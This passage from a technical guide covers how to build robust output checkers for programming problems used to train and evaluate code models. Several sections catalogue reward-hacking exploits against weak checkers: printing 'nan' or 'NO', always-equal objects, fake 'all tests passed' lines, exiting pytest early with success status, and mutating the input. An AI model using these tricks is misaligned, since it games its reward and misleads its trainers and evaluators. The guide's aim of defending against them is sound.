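            reject("output ends too early")
        self.pos += 1
        return self.tokens[self.pos - 1]

    def accept(self):
        if self.pos < len(self.tokens):
            reject("text left after the answer")
        finish("correct")
```

For the path problem, the checker calls `next` once for the weight, once for the count and once for each vertex, does its checks, and calls `accept`. As in testlib, the end check belongs in the function that accepts, and no other part of the checker should be able to return "correct". The sketch opens the file as bytes so that `split` recognises only ordinary white space. On decoded text, Python also splits at characters such as the non-breaking space. (Turning the tokens into numbers has pitfalls of its own, which the next section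 covers.)

The three rejection messages are worth logging separately. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to comparing answers, recommends extracting an answer and comparing it in separate steps, so that a missing answer doesn't look like a wrong one. If "text left after the answer" suddenly becomes common during training, the policy has changed what it prints, and someone should read a few of the outputs.

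### Oversized output

By default, testlib allows 128 MB per file and 32 MB per token. If the submitted output exceeds either limit, testlib rejects it with a format verdict. Problem setters can change both limits. The library checks file size only when it opens a file by name, so a checker that reads from standard input has no limit on total size.

Contest systems set much lower limits and usually apply them before the checker runs. Under ICPC's *Judging Details*, written for a contest run on DOMjudge, a program that prints more than 8 MB gets the verdict OUTPUT-LIMIT, a rejection with the same 20-minute penalty as a wrong answer. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* also lists 8 MB as the typical default, and Kattis monitors output size while the program runs. Testlib's limit is 16 times as high, so in such systems it is only a backstop.

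A sensible size limit is based on the longest correct output. If the path problem allowed 200,000 vertices, each would take up to six digits and a separator, so the path could fill about 1.4 MB. A limit of 8 MB leaves plenty of room. A limit below the longest correct output would make the checker reject correct answers on the largest tests.

How a system handles output over the limit matters more than the exact limit. Some systems cut the output at the limit and pass the shortened version to the checker. Li reported in *Large user output is silently trimmed* that the contest system PEG Judge cut output at 16 MB without notice. The checker then returned "wrong answer" because part of the output was missing, which misled contestants about what had gone wrong. Li asked for the system to report that the output exceeded the limit and skip the checker.

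Li's case produced a misleading rejection, but a silent cut can also cause a false acceptance. Suppose a program prints `8 3 1 3 4`, then 8 MB of spaces, then a second path. The cut removes the second path, the end check finds only white space, and the checker accepts. A cut in the middle of a number can also turn 1000 into 100 with no sign of damage. The checker can't tell that the text was shortened, so whatever captures the output has to count the bytes and reject the program if it prints too many. The Python sketch reads one byte more than it allows because, if it read exactly 8 MB, a file at the limit would look the same as a larger one.

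Output can be truncated even where nobody has set an output limit. *Memory limits*, from the programming-exercise platform Dodona, describes a Haskell evaluation with 100 MB of memory in which the judge's own output was cut short without an error. An enormous output can also exhaust the checker's memory and kill it, so the system needs a rule for what to do when there is no verdict.

### White space and the output specification

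White space is the only extra output that a checker can usually ignore safely. If the answer is a sequence of tokens, adding spaces or line breaks around them doesn't change the sequence, so the program can't use them to make a second guess. ICPC's rules allow white space at the start and end of the output and treat all runs of white space as equivalent. NWERC's *Jury Advice* (2025), from a European regional contest, accepts white space errors "within reason", but not the omission of all white space between two tokens, because that would change the answer. For example, joining 3 and 4 in `8 3 1 34` gives a vertex 34 that the graph doesn't have.

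The leniency does harm when the white space carries information. If a problem asks for two lists on two lines and doesn't ask for their lengths, "1 2" above "3" is a different answer from "1" above "2 3", but a checker that reads only tokens treats them as the same. The better remedy is to change the problem so that each list begins with its length. For problems that ask for a picture made of characters, Kattis has a setting that makes its standard checker reject changes in the amount of white space.

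All of these rules belong in the problem statement, because the policy sees the statement and not the checker. For the path problem, the output section could read:

> Print the weight of the path, the number of vertices on it, and the vertices in order. Separate the numbers with spaces or line breaks; extra white space is ignored. If several paths are heaviest, print any one of them. Print exactly one answer and no other text. Output larger than 8 MB is rejected.

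The sentence about other text prevents a common false rejection. In Python, `input("Enter n: ")` writes its prompt to standard output, so a correct program can fail on the first token. A checker that searched the output for something that looks like an answer would accept that program, but it would also bring back the rule that any answer counts. When the problem statement includes the requirement, the policy can learn to leave the prompt out.

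## Turning output text into values: malformed tokens, ranges and loose comparisons

After reading the whole output, a checker must convert the text tokens into lengths, positions and measurements before it can judge them. The usual conversion functions accept tokens that problem statements don't allow.

### Numbers outside their range

Zlobober gives two examples of a checker that reads a number without checking its range. In one, the program prints the length of a list and then its elements. With the variables renamed, the checker's code is:

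```cpp
int length = ouf.readInt();
vector<int> items;
for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
    items.push_back(ouf.readInt());
```

If the program prints a length of −5, the loop never runs and the checker continues with an empty list. Later checks may reject the empty list anyway, but the negative length does harm if the checker uses it again. Suppose the program can apply operations that shrink a number, and must minimize the final number plus the count of operations. A program that prints a count of −1000000 and no operations leaves the number unchanged but gets a very low total. If the checker accepts any total no higher than the jury's, the program passes every test.

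In the other example, the program prints a position and the checker looks up that position in an array. Zlobober warns that some contestant will surely print −42 or 2147483456. In C++, the checker reads memory outside the array and may crash (a later section covers crashes). In Python, a negative position counts from the end of the list, so the checker may continue with a wrong value.

For example, a problem might give the list 3, 5, 8, 11, with positions numbered from 0, and ask for two different positions whose values add up to 16. The correct answer is `1 3`, since 5 + 11 = 16. But a Python checker without a range check also accepts `2 -2`, because the two numbers are different, both refer to the 8, and 8 + 8 = 16.

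Zlobober fixes this by stating the range in the call that reads the number. With `ouf.readInt(0, n)` for the length and `ouf.readInt(0, A.size() - 1)` for the position, testlib rejects an out-of-range value before any other code can use it. The range can depend on what the checker has already read. In the path problem, the vertex count must lie between 2 and n, and each vertex between 1 and n. The upper limit also matters, because a checker that reserves space for two billion elements can run out of memory.

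### A checker that deletes characters

A range check isn't enough when a token has internal structure. *CodeHacker* prints the source of a weak checker from CodeContests+ for Codeforces problem 25B. In that problem, the program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits, separated by hyphens. For "1234" the only correct output is `12-34`.

The checker reads a line, deletes all the spaces and splits the rest at the hyphens. It then checks that every group consists of two or three digits and that the groups joined together give the original number. Tracing the code by hand gives these results:

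| Submitted output | Groups after splitting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `12-34` | 12, 34 | accepted |
| `12-34-` | 12, 34 | accepted |
| `1 2-34` | 12, 34 | accepted |
| `12--34` | 12, empty, 34 | rejected |
| `-12-34` | empty, 12, 34 | rejected |
| `12-34--` | 12, 34, empty | rejected |
| `12-3a` | 12, 3a | rejected |

The trailing hyphen gets through because C++'s `getline` function reads up to the next hyphen and discards the hyphen. After the last hyphen in `12-34-` there is nothing left to read, so the next call fails and the loop ends without recording an empty group. In `12--34`, the call after the first hyphen immediately finds the second, which produces an empty group that the length check rejects.

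*CodeHacker* describes the problem more broadly, saying that the checker may crash or misbehave on consecutive, leading or trailing hyphens, and that some implementations don't properly check for white space or letters. In the printed code, none of the outputs in the table causes a crash, and only a single trailing hyphen or extra spaces get through. Because the checker already rejects `12--34`, a test with that output would pass and wrongly suggest to someone repairing the checker that it handles hyphens correctly.

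The repaired checker in *CodeHacker* splits the line with its own loop, which keeps the empty group after a trailing hyphen, and it rejects any white space in the line. This closes both gaps, but it also rejects `12-34` followed by a space, which contests with rules like ICPC's would accept. Reading a single token avoids the problem. With the Python reader from the previous section, the whole check is short:

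```python
token = out.next()
if not re.fullmatch(rb"[0-9]{2,3}(-[0-9]{2,3})*", token):
    reject("not groups of two or three digits")
if token.replace(b"-", b"") != phone_number:
    reject("digits differ from the input")
out.accept()
```

The pattern describes what the problem allows, so the author doesn't have to think of every malformed output. It rejects `1 2-34` because the first token, `1`, doesn't fit. The checker needs `fullmatch` because Python's `match` only requires the beginning of the token to fit and would let `12-34-` through again.

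The original flaw would probably not matter much in training. A trailing hyphen is a common slip, made by a loop that prints a hyphen after every group, and the program still has to find a valid split. Deleting characters is far more dangerous when their placement is the answer. Suppose a problem asks where to put spaces in 1234 so that the numbers add up to 46, and the answer is `12 34`. If the checker deletes spaces from both the submitted output and the jury answer before comparing them, a program can print its input unchanged and pass.

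### What Python accepts as a number

Python's `int` and `float` functions suit programmers who want flexible input, so they accept several forms that a problem statement wouldn't:

| Token | `int` gives | `float` gives |
|---|---|---|
| `1_000` | 1000 | 1000 |
| `+5` | 5 | 5 |
| `007` | 7 | 7 |
| `1e3` | an error | 1000 |
| `nan` | an error | NaN ("not a number") |
| `infinity` | an error | infinity |
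| `1e999` | an error | infinity |

The first three forms are mostly harmless, because a program that prints `1_000` still has to find the right answer, 1000. These forms become a problem if the checker tests some conditions on the text and others on the converted values. Suppose the output must contain three different numbers, and the checker counts the different tokens before converting them. The output `7 07 007` would pass that test, although all three tokens convert to 7.

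A stricter function for reading integers checks the form and then the range:

```python
INTEGER = re.compile(rb"0|-?[1-9][0-9]{0,18}")

def read_int(out, low, high):
    token = out.next()
    if not INTEGER.fullmatch(token):
        reject("not an integer")
    value = int(token)
    if not low <= value <= high:
        reject("integer out of range")
    return value
```

The pattern allows up to 19 digits, enough for any signed 64-bit integer, so a token with a million digits never reaches `int`. It also rejects `+5` and `007`. Few programs print these forms by default, but rejecting them is hard to justify if the problem statement doesn't rule them out, so the statement should mention the rule.

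Decimals need a looser pattern. By default, C++ prints 1500000.0 as `1.5e+06` and Python prints 0.0000001 as `1e-07`, so a checker that allowed only digits and a decimal point would reject correct programs. A pattern that allows exponents also allows `1e999`, so the checker also has to test the converted value with `math.isfinite`.

A checker should parse and compare integer answers as integers. A double-precision number has 53 bits of precision, so it can't represent every integer above 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Near 10¹⁸, neighbouring values are 128 apart, so a checker that converts both answers with `float` treats 1000000000000000001 and 1000000000000000000 as equal.

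### NaN and infinity

As Horváth and Verhoeff (2003) explain in *Numerical Difficulties in Pre-University Informatics Education and Competitions*, the standard for floating-point arithmetic defines 1/0 as infinity, but 0/0 has no sensible value and gives NaN. Every ordered comparison with NaN is false. This breaks a very natural way of writing a tolerance test, where x is the submitted value and y is the jury's:

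```python
if abs(x - y) > 1e-6:
    reject("wrong value")
```

If x is NaN, the difference is NaN too. The test for whether it exceeds 10⁻⁶ then returns false, so the checker doesn't reject x. A range test such as "reject if x < 0 or x > 100" fails in the same way.

This may be one of the worst checker flaws for training, because a program can pass every test by printing `nan`, without attempting the problem. It can also happen easily by accident. A C++ program that divides zero by zero in floating point usually keeps running and prints `nan` or `-nan`, so a failed attempt at a geometry problem could well pass and be reinforced by training.

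The fix is to state the condition for acceptance and reject everything else, as in `if not abs(x - y) <= 1e-6`. But NaN can be lost before this test runs. Suppose the answer is a list of decimals, and the checker tracks the largest error, starting from 0, with `worst = max(worst, abs(x - y))`. Python's `max` replaces its first argument only if a later one is greater. NaN is never greater than another number, so `worst` keeps its old value. A list consisting entirely of `nan` therefore ends with a worst error of 0, and even the corrected test accepts it.

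Infinity can pass a test for relative error. Some checkers scale the tolerance by the larger of the two values:

```python
abs(x - y) <= 1e-6 * max(abs(x), abs(y))
```

If x is infinite and y is 5, both sides of the inequality are infinite. Infinity is less than or equal to infinity, so the checker accepts `inf` whenever the expected answer is finite.

*testlib.h* (Mirzayanov, 2005) checks for NaN and infinity before applying any tolerance, and immediately fails a submission that outputs either one when the jury's value is a finite number. Its changelog lists a fix for a NaN bug in the library's number parser, so even experienced checker authors can get this wrong. In Python, a checker can call `math.isclose`, which returns `False` when it compares NaN or infinity with a finite number, or it can reject both values when it reads the output.

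### Absolute and relative tolerance

Ordinary decimals also need some leeway, because two correct programs may round differently. Horváth and Verhoeff define two measures of error. If y is the exact value and x the approximation, they are

$$\text{absolute error} = |y - x|, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{|y - x|}{|y|}$$

The relative error stays the same if the units change, which is why scientists and engineers usually prefer it. It is undefined when the exact value is zero. Each measure is generous where the other is strict, as a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ shows:

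| Correct value | Submitted value | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000004 | 0 | accepted | rejected |
| 3000000 | 3000002 | rejected | accepted |
| 0 | 0.0000001 | accepted | undefined |

The standard comparison function in Mirzayanov's library accepts a value if either the absolute or the relative error is small enough, so it accepts all three rows. This is reasonable for a measured length of 3,000,000, and many problem statements include this rule. But if 3,000,000 is the number of ways to do something, 3,000,002 is wrong, so checkers should allow no tolerance for whole-number answers.

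A fixed absolute tolerance is most dangerous when the correct answers are small. CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, which evaluates solutions to Codeforces problems, accepts any number that differs from the stored answer by less than 0.01. If the correct answer is 0.001, the checker accepts 0.009, which is nine times the correct value, and it also accepts 0. On a problem that asks for a small probability, a program that always prints 0 could pass every test.

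A tolerance does more harm when a program can easily land inside it without solving the problem. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a tolerance of 10% was wide enough to keep a policy's performance well below that of clean training. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is much harder to meet by guessing, since a program that gets six digits right has usually done the calculation.

Tolerance can also hide the difference between two possible answers. Horváth and Verhoeff give two routes between points with small integer coordinates, one 40.73788394060 long and the other 40.73788394062. If a problem asks for the longer route and the checker compares lengths to within 10⁻⁶, it accepts either. An exact comparison is possible, but it takes three rounds of squaring to reduce it to 699,482,995,200 versus 699,482,995,201.

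They recommend avoiding floating-point numbers in competitions wherever possible. The organisers of the 2002 International Olympiad in Informatics did this in a problem about bus terminals by replacing the straight-line distances in an earlier draft with the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, which is always an integer if the coordinates are. Anyone assembling training problems can similarly favour those with integer answers, so that the checker needs no tolerance.

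### Ignoring order, repetition or case

Many checkers simplify both outputs before comparing them, for example by sorting them. Sorting is correct when the problem allows the answer in any order, but it makes the checker accept wrong answers when the order matters. If the task is to sort a list, a program can pass by printing the list as it received it. If the task is topological sorting, a program can pass by printing the nodes in any order.

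Python's sets discard repetition as well as order. The prime factors of 12 are 2, 2 and 3, but a checker that compares sets also accepts `2 3` and `2 3 3 3`. When order doesn't matter, comparing sorted lists is safer, because sorting keeps the repeated values.

Ignoring case is useful for problems that accept both "YES" and "Yes", but CCFlows converts everything to lower case on every problem. If the task is to capitalise the first letter of a word, a program can print the word unchanged and pass. The same code turns every line break into a space, so it can't check answers that depend on where the lines end.

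Each of these simplifications is correct for some problems, but applying them to all problems is a mistake. A checker written for one problem can follow that problem's output specification. A general comparison program relies on guesses about what each problem accepts, and its developers tend to add another simplification whenever a correct solution fails.

### Chains of fallback comparisons

Many of the test programs used to evaluate and train code-writing models derive from the one in APPS, a benchmark of Python programming problems. According to a comment in its source, CCFlows is based heavily on the APPS code. inclusionAI's *Support functioncall for math and code verify*, a change to the reinforcement learning system AReaL, includes a related version adapted from LiveCodeBench's test code. It also includes a script for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on APPS problems, in groups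 of eight.

Some APPS problems ask for a function instead of a program that prints its answer. For these, the code in inclusionAI's version compares the value that the function returns with the stored answer as follows:

1. If the function returned a tuple (a fixed list in Python), convert it to an ordinary list.
2. Accept if the result equals the stored answer.
3. Otherwise, if the stored answer is a non-empty list, accept if the result equals the first element of that list.
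4. Otherwise, if the result begins with a tuple, convert its inner tuples to lists and compare it with that first element again.

Step 3 is probably there because some datasets wrap each answer in an extra list, so that 7 is stored as `[7]`. But the code treats answers that really are lists the same way, so if the stored answer is `[3, 5]`, returning 3 is enough. If the task is to return all the divisors of a number in increasing order, a function that always returns 1 passes every test, because the first divisor is always 1.

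This code can also be exploited because it compares Python objects instead of text. A program can define an integer type whose equality test always returns true, and Python runs that test when the harness evaluates `output == expected`. The harness converts the result to text beforehand, but only for its log, and the custom integer passes through the conversion without an error. Comparing a value rebuilt from that text would prevent the exploit. The trick is closer to tampering than to an ordinary wrong answer, and it doesn't work against a checker that reads a file.

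CCFlows applies its fallbacks to printed output. After the changes to case and white space, the code splits both outputs into tokens and normally requires the same number in each. It accepts a pair of tokens if they are the same text, equal as integers, or less than 0.01 apart as decimals. `nan` fails against an ordinary number because their difference does not test as less than 0.01.

The last fallback can accept answers that the one before it rejected. The two large integers from earlier, 1000000000000000001 and 1000000000000000000, differ both as text and as integers. The code then converts them to floating point, where their difference is 0, and accepts the pair. A program that computes a large count in floating point and gets the last digits wrong would pass.

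Any such chain accepts every output that at least one of its comparisons accepts, because each comparison can only accept an output or pass it to the next. If three comparisons accept 1%, 2% and 3% of wrong outputs, the chain accepts between 3% and 6% of them. Putting a strict comparison first doesn't help, because outputs that fail it still go on to the looser ones. CCFlows runs its chain separately for each token, so it also accepts outputs that no single rule would accept in full. If the stored answer is `yes 0.5`, it accepts `yes 0.504`, because the text rule accepts `yes` and the decimal rule accepts `0.504`.

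People add fallbacks because they reduce false rejections. They are harmless when every comparison in the chain is sound for the problem. For example, the ScaleBox design by Zheng and colleagues puts an exact comparison ahead of a proper checker, which adds no false acceptances as long as the stored answer is right. With a mixed dataset, it is safer to decide once, before training, which comparison each problem needs. Wrapped answers can be unwrapped at the same time, so that the harness can apply a single rule to each problem.

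CCFlows also has an optional mode for truncated tests, which is off by default in its main function. Tests copied from a website sometimes break off in "...", and in this mode the code tries to check the output against whatever part of the answer is available. It drops the last line of the submitted output and accepts the output if nothing remains. A program that prints nothing, or any single line, therefore passes every such test. The code also ignores two kinds of error in the submitted program, because a shortened input might have caused them. For training, it is better to discard these tests.

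## Checking what the output claims

An output can have the right form and still be false. The path in the earlier output `8 2 1 4` weighs only 4, but all the tokens are integers within their ranges and no text follows the answer, so a checker that compares only the printed weight with the jury's would accept it.

The damage is limited on this problem because a program still has to work out the number 8. It is much worse when the number is easy to find but the construction is hard. Suppose a problem asks for the fewest rounds in which n teams can all play each other, along with a schedule. For even n the minimum is always n − 1, so a program could print that number and then an arbitrary schedule.

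### Recomputing each claim

The output for the path problem contains several claims, and each needs its own check. The table shows what a checker accepts when it omits one check but performs the others correctly. The jury's value is 8 in every row. Two rows use a different weight for edge 2-4 because no output can exploit those omissions on the original graph.

| Omitted check | Wrong output that passes | What is wrong with it |
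|---|---|---|
| Printed weight equals the path's weight | `8 2 1 4` | the path weighs 4 |
| Count equals the number of vertices | `8 2 1 3 4` | the path has three vertices |
| Path begins at vertex 1 | `8 3 2 1 4` | it begins at 2 |
| Path ends at vertex 4 | `8 4 1 2 4 3` (if edge 2-4 weighs 1) | it ends at 3 |
| Every step follows an edge | `8 4 1 3 2 4` (if edge 2-4 weighs 3) | 3 and 2 share no edge |
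| No vertex repeats | `8 4 1 4 2 4` | it visits 4 twice |
| Weight equals the jury's | `4 2 1 4` | a heavier path exists |

A C++ checker can accept a path with a missing edge if it stores edge weights in a map and looks them up with square brackets, because looking up an absent pair returns 0 and so adds 0 to the path's total weight. Zlobober stores the weights in a map, but for the submitted path his checkers test whether each pair exists before adding its weight. In Python, `edges.get(pair, 0)` has the same flaw.

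A missing check can also show up as a judge error. On the original graph, a checker that ignores where the path ends would compute a weight of 10 for `10 4 1 3 4 2`. If the checker accepts any path at least as heavy as the jury's, the program passes. If the checker reports a better answer as a judge error, someone will look for a mistake in the jury's solution even though the mistake is in the checker.

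The checks that matter depend on the problem. cplib's *Checker*, a guide to another C++ library, has a similar example, where a program prints a shortest path's length and then the path. The sample checker recomputes the length and checks the endpoints and edges, but it lets vertices repeat. This is safe because all the weights are positive, so a path that returns to a vertex can't be shortest. If the problem asked for the heaviest path, a program could get past the same checker by going back and forth along one edge until its path weighed more than the jury's.

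### One function for both answers

A checker also has to allow for errors in the jury's answer. Zlobober's example of a bad checker validates the submitted path carefully, but for the jury's path it only adds up the weights. It returns "wrong answer" whenever the two totals differ. If the jury's solution missed the best path, the checker rejects every program that found it.

His remedy is a function called `readAns`, which reads an answer from whichever file it receives, checks it and returns its value. The checker calls it once for the jury answer and once for the submitted output. In Python, with the reader from the earlier sections, the pattern looks like this:

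```python
def read_answer(out):
    weight = read_int(out, 1, 10**18)
    count = read_int(out, 2, n)
    path = [read_int(out, 1, n) for _ in range(count)]
    if path[0] != start or path[-1] != finish:
        out.reject("wrong endpoints")
    if len(set(path)) < count:
        out.reject("vertex repeated")
    total = 0
    for pair in zip(path, path[1:]):
        if pair not in edges:
            out.reject("no such edge")
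        total += edges[pair]
    if total != weight:
        out.reject("printed weight differs from the path's")
    return total

jury_total = read_answer(jury)
total = read_answer(submitted)
if total > jury_total:
    judge_error("heavier than the jury's path")
if total < jury_total:
    submitted.reject("a heavier path exists")
submitted.accept()
```

Here `edges` holds each edge in both directions, and `out.reject` replaces the earlier function `reject`, including inside `read_int` and the reader. `out.reject` returns "wrong answer" if the fault is in the submitted output and a judge error if it is in the jury answer. In testlib, `stream.quitf` makes this distinction automatically. OI Wiki's *Checker*, a Chinese version of the guide, warns against calling the global `ensuref` inside `readAns`, because it reports a judge error even when the contestant's output is at fault, whereas `stream.ensuref`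 reports the correct verdict.

Zlobober's good checker, as printed, has a bug. `readAns` uses the global variables `s` and `t` as the path's endpoints, but `main` reads the endpoints into new local variables with the same names, so the globals stay at 0. No path starts at vertex 0, so the checker would reject the jury's path and return "fail" on every test. OI Wiki's version has the same bug. Deleting `int` before the two local names fixes it. Running the checker with the jury's answer as the submitted output would reveal the bug immediately.

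If the shared function lacks a check, neither file gets that check, so a passing jury answer doesn't show that the function is strict enough.

### Claims with a witness and claims without one

The printed path is a witness that some path weighs 8, since the checker can confirm the weight by adding up the edges. Nothing in the output shows that no path weighs 9, so when the checker accepts a path as the heaviest, it relies on the jury having found the best one. It can reject a path as too light without relying on that, because it has already verified a heavier one.

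Checking a claim that no solution exists poses the same difficulty. Many problems ask for "YES" and a construction, or "NO" if none exists. Zlobober notes that `readAns` can handle these too, by returning 1 for "YES" with a valid construction and 0 for "NO". If the jury has a construction and the program prints "NO", the program is wrong. If the program prints a valid construction and the jury's answer is "NO", the jury is wrong. If both answers are "NO", the checker accepts on the assumption that the jury is right.

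A careless checker might validate any construction it finds in the output and accept if no check fails. An output of "NO" has no construction to check, so a program that always prints "NO" passes every test. This is one of the easiest exploits for a policy to find, because a program that fails to solve a hard problem may well print "NO" anyway.

When a program answers "no" without evidence, the answer can be wrong even if careful programmers wrote the program. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a planarity test, which decides whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges, that Mehlhorn and Näher added to their algorithm library LEDA in 1991. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that the test had rejected, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took several days to find the bug and concluded that a program should justify its answers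 in a way its user can easily check.

### Program checking and certifying algorithms

The theory of checking individual results goes back to Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, and to earlier versions of that work from the late 1980s. Their program checker for a function f receives a program P that is supposed to compute f, an input x and a number k. It must satisfy two conditions:

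- If P is correct on every input, the checker returns "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker returns "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other inputs, either verdict is acceptable. The checker may run P on inputs other than x and compare the results. An output checker usually can't do this because it receives only the output of a single run.

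McConnell and colleagues instead make the program supply evidence. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and produces an output y together with a witness w. A checker then evaluates a condition W(x, y, w), chosen so that

$$W(x,y,w) \;\Rightarrow\; y \text{ is a correct output for } x$$

W must be easy to evaluate, and the proof that W implies correctness must also be easy. Proving that a witness always exists may be very difficult, but nobody needs that proof to trust a particular answer.

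Their first example is deciding whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. The witness for "yes" is the colouring, and for "no" it is a cycle with an odd number of edges. The graph in the path problem contains the cycle 1-2-4-1, which has three edges. If 1 is red, 2 must be green and 4 red, but then the edge from 4 back to 1 joins two red vertices. No colouring can avoid this, so the graph isn't bipartite.

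The checker doesn't need a jury answer to verify either a "YES" or a "NO". For "NO 3 1 2 4", it confirms that the cycle length, 3, is odd and that edges 1-2, 2-4 and 4-1 exist. It doesn't need to check for repeated vertices, because colours must alternate along any closed walk, so any closed walk of odd length rules out a valid two-colouring. If the graph lacked edge 1-4, the program could print "YES" with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 green, and the checker would check that each of the four remaining edges joins a red vertex to a green one.

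A program can find either witness with the usual algorithm. It colours one vertex, gives each uncoloured neighbour the opposite colour, and records which vertex each colour came from. If an edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the program traces both back to the start to get the odd cycle.

### Witnesses for the best answer

Some claims of optimality have witnesses too. Suppose the path problem asked for the lightest path instead of the heaviest. The answer would be the direct edge, with weight 4, and a program could prove it by labelling vertices 1 to 4 with the numbers 0, 4, 5 and 4. The checker confirms that the starting vertex has label 0 and that the labels at the two ends of each edge differ by no more than the edge's weight. Each step along a path then raises the label by at most the step's weight, so any path from vertex 1 to vertex 4 weighs at least 4.

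McConnell and colleagues use such labels without a path, and add the condition that every vertex except the start has an edge that exactly accounts for its label. This condition proves that no label is too low, but only if all weights are positive. If a zero-weight edge joins two vertices, each can account for the other's label of 0, even when both are at distance 1. A checker that is sound for positive weights can therefore accept wrong distances when zero weights are allowed.

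Sorting shows how much one omitted condition can matter. A checker that only tests whether the output is in order accepts `1 2 3` for any input. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a witness that lists where each output element came from in the input. The validator must confirm that each listed position exists, holds the right value and appears only once. Without the last condition, a program given `3 1 2` could print `1 1 1` and claim that all three came from position 2. (An output checker can simply sort the input and compare, which is usually easier.)

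Checkers for witnesses tend to be short. LEDA's program for finding the largest set of edges with no shared endpoints has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. For planarity, the program has 900 lines and the checker has 130. Short programs are easier to get right and sometimes even to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* gives such a proof for a shortest-path checker.

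### Trusting the jury, or searching small cases

Most contest problems ask only for a "NO" or an optimal value, without proof. Changing the statement to require a witness would make the problem harder and cause all existing correct submissions to fail. The checker normally has to rely on the jury answer, so it matters how well that answer has been verified.

A program can verify the jury's answer on small inputs by trying every possibility. A graph with 10 vertices has at most 109,601 simple paths between two given vertices, and a computer can list them almost instantly. With 20 vertices there may be about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Someone preparing the path problem could therefore run the jury's solution on thousands of small random graphs and compare its answers with those from exhaustive search. This would soon expose a mistake such as always following the heaviest edge. The comparison takes little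 time and catches most wrong algorithms, but it wouldn't prove the jury's answers right on large graphs, where overflow or a time limit might cause errors.

A wrong jury answer matters more in training than in a contest. Contestants complain about it and the organisers correct it, whereas a policy learns to produce it.

### When checking is as hard as solving

A short witness isn't always available. McConnell and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no question has short, quickly checkable witnesses for both answers, it belongs to the class NP ∩ coNP. Deciding whether a graph has a simple path heavier than a given value is NP-complete, so such witnesses for every "no" would imply that NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Particular cases can still be certified. McConnell and colleagues cite Applegate and others, who certified an optimal tour of 85,900 cities by splitting the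 possible tours into groups and proving a lower bound for each.

A trusted jury answer avoids the difficulty, because the setters solve each test once and the checker only compares values. It doesn't help when the output is an object with a property that is hard to verify. Suppose the path problem were reversed, so that a program is given a number k and must print a graph whose heaviest simple path from the first vertex to the last weighs exactly k. Every program may print a different graph, so the checker has to solve the path problem for each graph.

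One option is a slow checker that records the best path for each set of visited vertices and each final vertex. This standard method takes roughly 2ⁿn² steps for n vertices, which is about 7 million for 15 vertices, 420 million for 20 and 3 × 10¹⁸ for 50. With eight rollouts and 25 tests, a checker that takes ten seconds per test uses about 33 minutes of processor time each time the problem comes up. That is practical for a few problems but not for a whole dataset.

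Smaller tests make a full check faster, but they also let slow algorithms pass. Adding large tests doesn't solve this if the checker has no trusted optimum for them and verifies only the easy conditions. A program can then get full reward by searching exhaustively on the small tests and printing any valid path on the large ones.

Random tests can sometimes check a whole output quickly. McConnell and colleagues describe Freivalds's test of whether an n × n matrix C equals the product AB, with arithmetic modulo 2. The checker picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, these results differ with probability at least one half, so a test with 20 independent vectors misses an error less than once in a million. Each comparison takes about n² steps, far fewer than multiplying the matrices in the usual way. The checker should draw new vectors every time, because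 a fixed set would miss the same wrong matrices on every run.

Checking only the easy conditions is riskier. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, the checker tested the format and whether each value was allowed, but not whether the whole solution was correct. Of the answers it accepted from Qwen3-4B before training, 73% were wrong.

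After GRPO training on these verdicts, the model solved 74.38% of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts, up from 71.25%. With a method that learns only from rejected answers, it reached 79.37%. Judging by the scores, the test probably had about 160 puzzles, so the two methods differ by only about eight. This measure can also rise while the model's typical attempt gets worse. Learning only from rejections makes sense for tasks that have no complete check, but it doesn't justify writing an incomplete checker when a complete one is possible.

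Dropping a problem is usually best when a full check is too slow, small tests would change the problem, and there is no trusted answer. Training sets contain thousands of problems, so losing one matters little, while a problem whose checker accepts unproven claims can keep rewarding the same wrong program.

### Success messages from the judged program

Some judging systems never compare the answer. When a problem asks for a function, a system may append test code to the submission, run everything as one program, and look for a line such as "all tests passed" in the output. The submission can print that line itself and exit before the tests begin. It doesn't have to alter the judging system, because the system accepts the line without checking that the tests ran, much like the checker that accepts `8 2 1 4`.

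An exit status is no more reliable as evidence. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that end the Python test runner pytest with a successful status before it records any failures. The study's stricter evaluator loads the submission in a separate process, calls the function on each test input, and compares the returned value with the expected one as text. A submission that exits early returns no value, so it fails. Comparing text also defeats the always-equal values described in the previous section.

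Submitted code may also be able to read the expected values and return them if they are in the same process. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) gives an example from an existing benchmark, where the expected value "ace" is in an environment that the submitted code controls. A secret success message has the same weakness if the submission can read it.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) warns in its audit checklist against trusting test reports, reward files or logs from an environment that the judged agent controls. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics, copies only the agent's submission into a fresh workspace and checks the proofs there, so the agent's report of success has no effect on its score.

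Even a comparison made outside the submission can go wrong if the submission can change the input. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* includes such a flaw among 26 kinds of exploit built for experiments: the verifier computes the expected output from the same input object that it passed to the submitted code. For example, a sorting test might run these lines:

```python
result = submitted_sort(data)
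passed = result == sorted(data)
```

A function that empties `data` and returns an empty list passes, because the checker then sorts the emptied list and also gets an empty list. McConnell and colleagues recommend that the checker keep a private copy of the input. Here that means giving the function `data.copy()`, or a deep copy if the list contains other lists, and running the function in a separate process so that it can't reach the original.

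## What to return when the checker crashes, hangs or cannot decide

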